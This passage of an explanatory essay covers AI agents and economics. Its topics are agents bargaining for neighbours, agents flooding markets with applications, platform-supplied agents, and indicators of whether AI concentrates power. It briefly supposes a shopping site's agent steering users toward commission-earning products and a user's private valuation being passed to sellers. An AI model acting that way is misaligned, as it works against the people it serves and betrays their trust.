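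Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that personal agents could make such deals practical in much of social life. Neighbours' agents could negotiate over noise, for example, so a planning office wouldn't have to guess how much each neighbour minds it. This is close to Hayek's ideal, since the people who hold the knowledge would use it themselves. Krier still wants laws to limit what agents can agree to.

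Who gets paid depends on who starts with which rights. If the law lets the café open late, the neighbours would have to pay it more than £600 to close, which is more than the noise costs them. The café opens late either way, but now the neighbours get nothing. Even when bargaining is easy, people can exaggerate their losses. If every neighbour claims to lose £20, the café will refuse to pay and a worthwhile deal will fail.

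*The Coasean Singularity?* (Peyman Shahidi and co-authors, 2025) considers how AI agents would change markets. An agent could compare hundreds of offers, read the contracts and haggle, which would help customers who now give up and accept the first price. But when communication takes little effort, participants can also receive more messages than they can usefully sort through. If 100 job-seekers each apply to 10 of 50 employers, an employer receives an average of 20 applications. If their agents apply everywhere, each employer receives 100 and learns less about who most wants the job.

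It also matters whether people bring their own agent or use one that a platform supplies. A shopping site's agent may favour products that earn the site a commission. Even an independent agent needs a lot of information about its user to bargain well, including the highest price she would pay. If its developer shared that information with sellers, she would be in the same position as the baking-course customers whose valuations the bakery knew exactly.

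Competition between developers would let customers switch to another agent, and Goldfarb also expects it to limit developers' power. But the same competition pushes firms to replace staff with AI, which is how Kulveit and colleagues think people lose influence. A market with ten equally good AI developers could protect customers from any one of them and still leave workers with little bargaining power.

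### Which way power might move

Several developments would show whether AI was concentrating power or dispersing it:

| What to watch | Concentration more likely if | Dispersal more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Police and military AI | It obeys one person, who can have it retrained | Several people must approve changes, and courts can inspect it |
| Lead among developers | The gap between internal and public models grows | Rivals and open-weight models stay within a few months |
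| Government revenue | It shifts to AI companies in states with weak institutions | Citizens own shares in AI profits that no government can easily cancel |
| Personal agents | Platforms supply them and keep users' records | Users can take their records to a rival |

Governments can measure some of these already. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. The gap between internal and public models is the hardest to measure, because only the developers have both sets of results.
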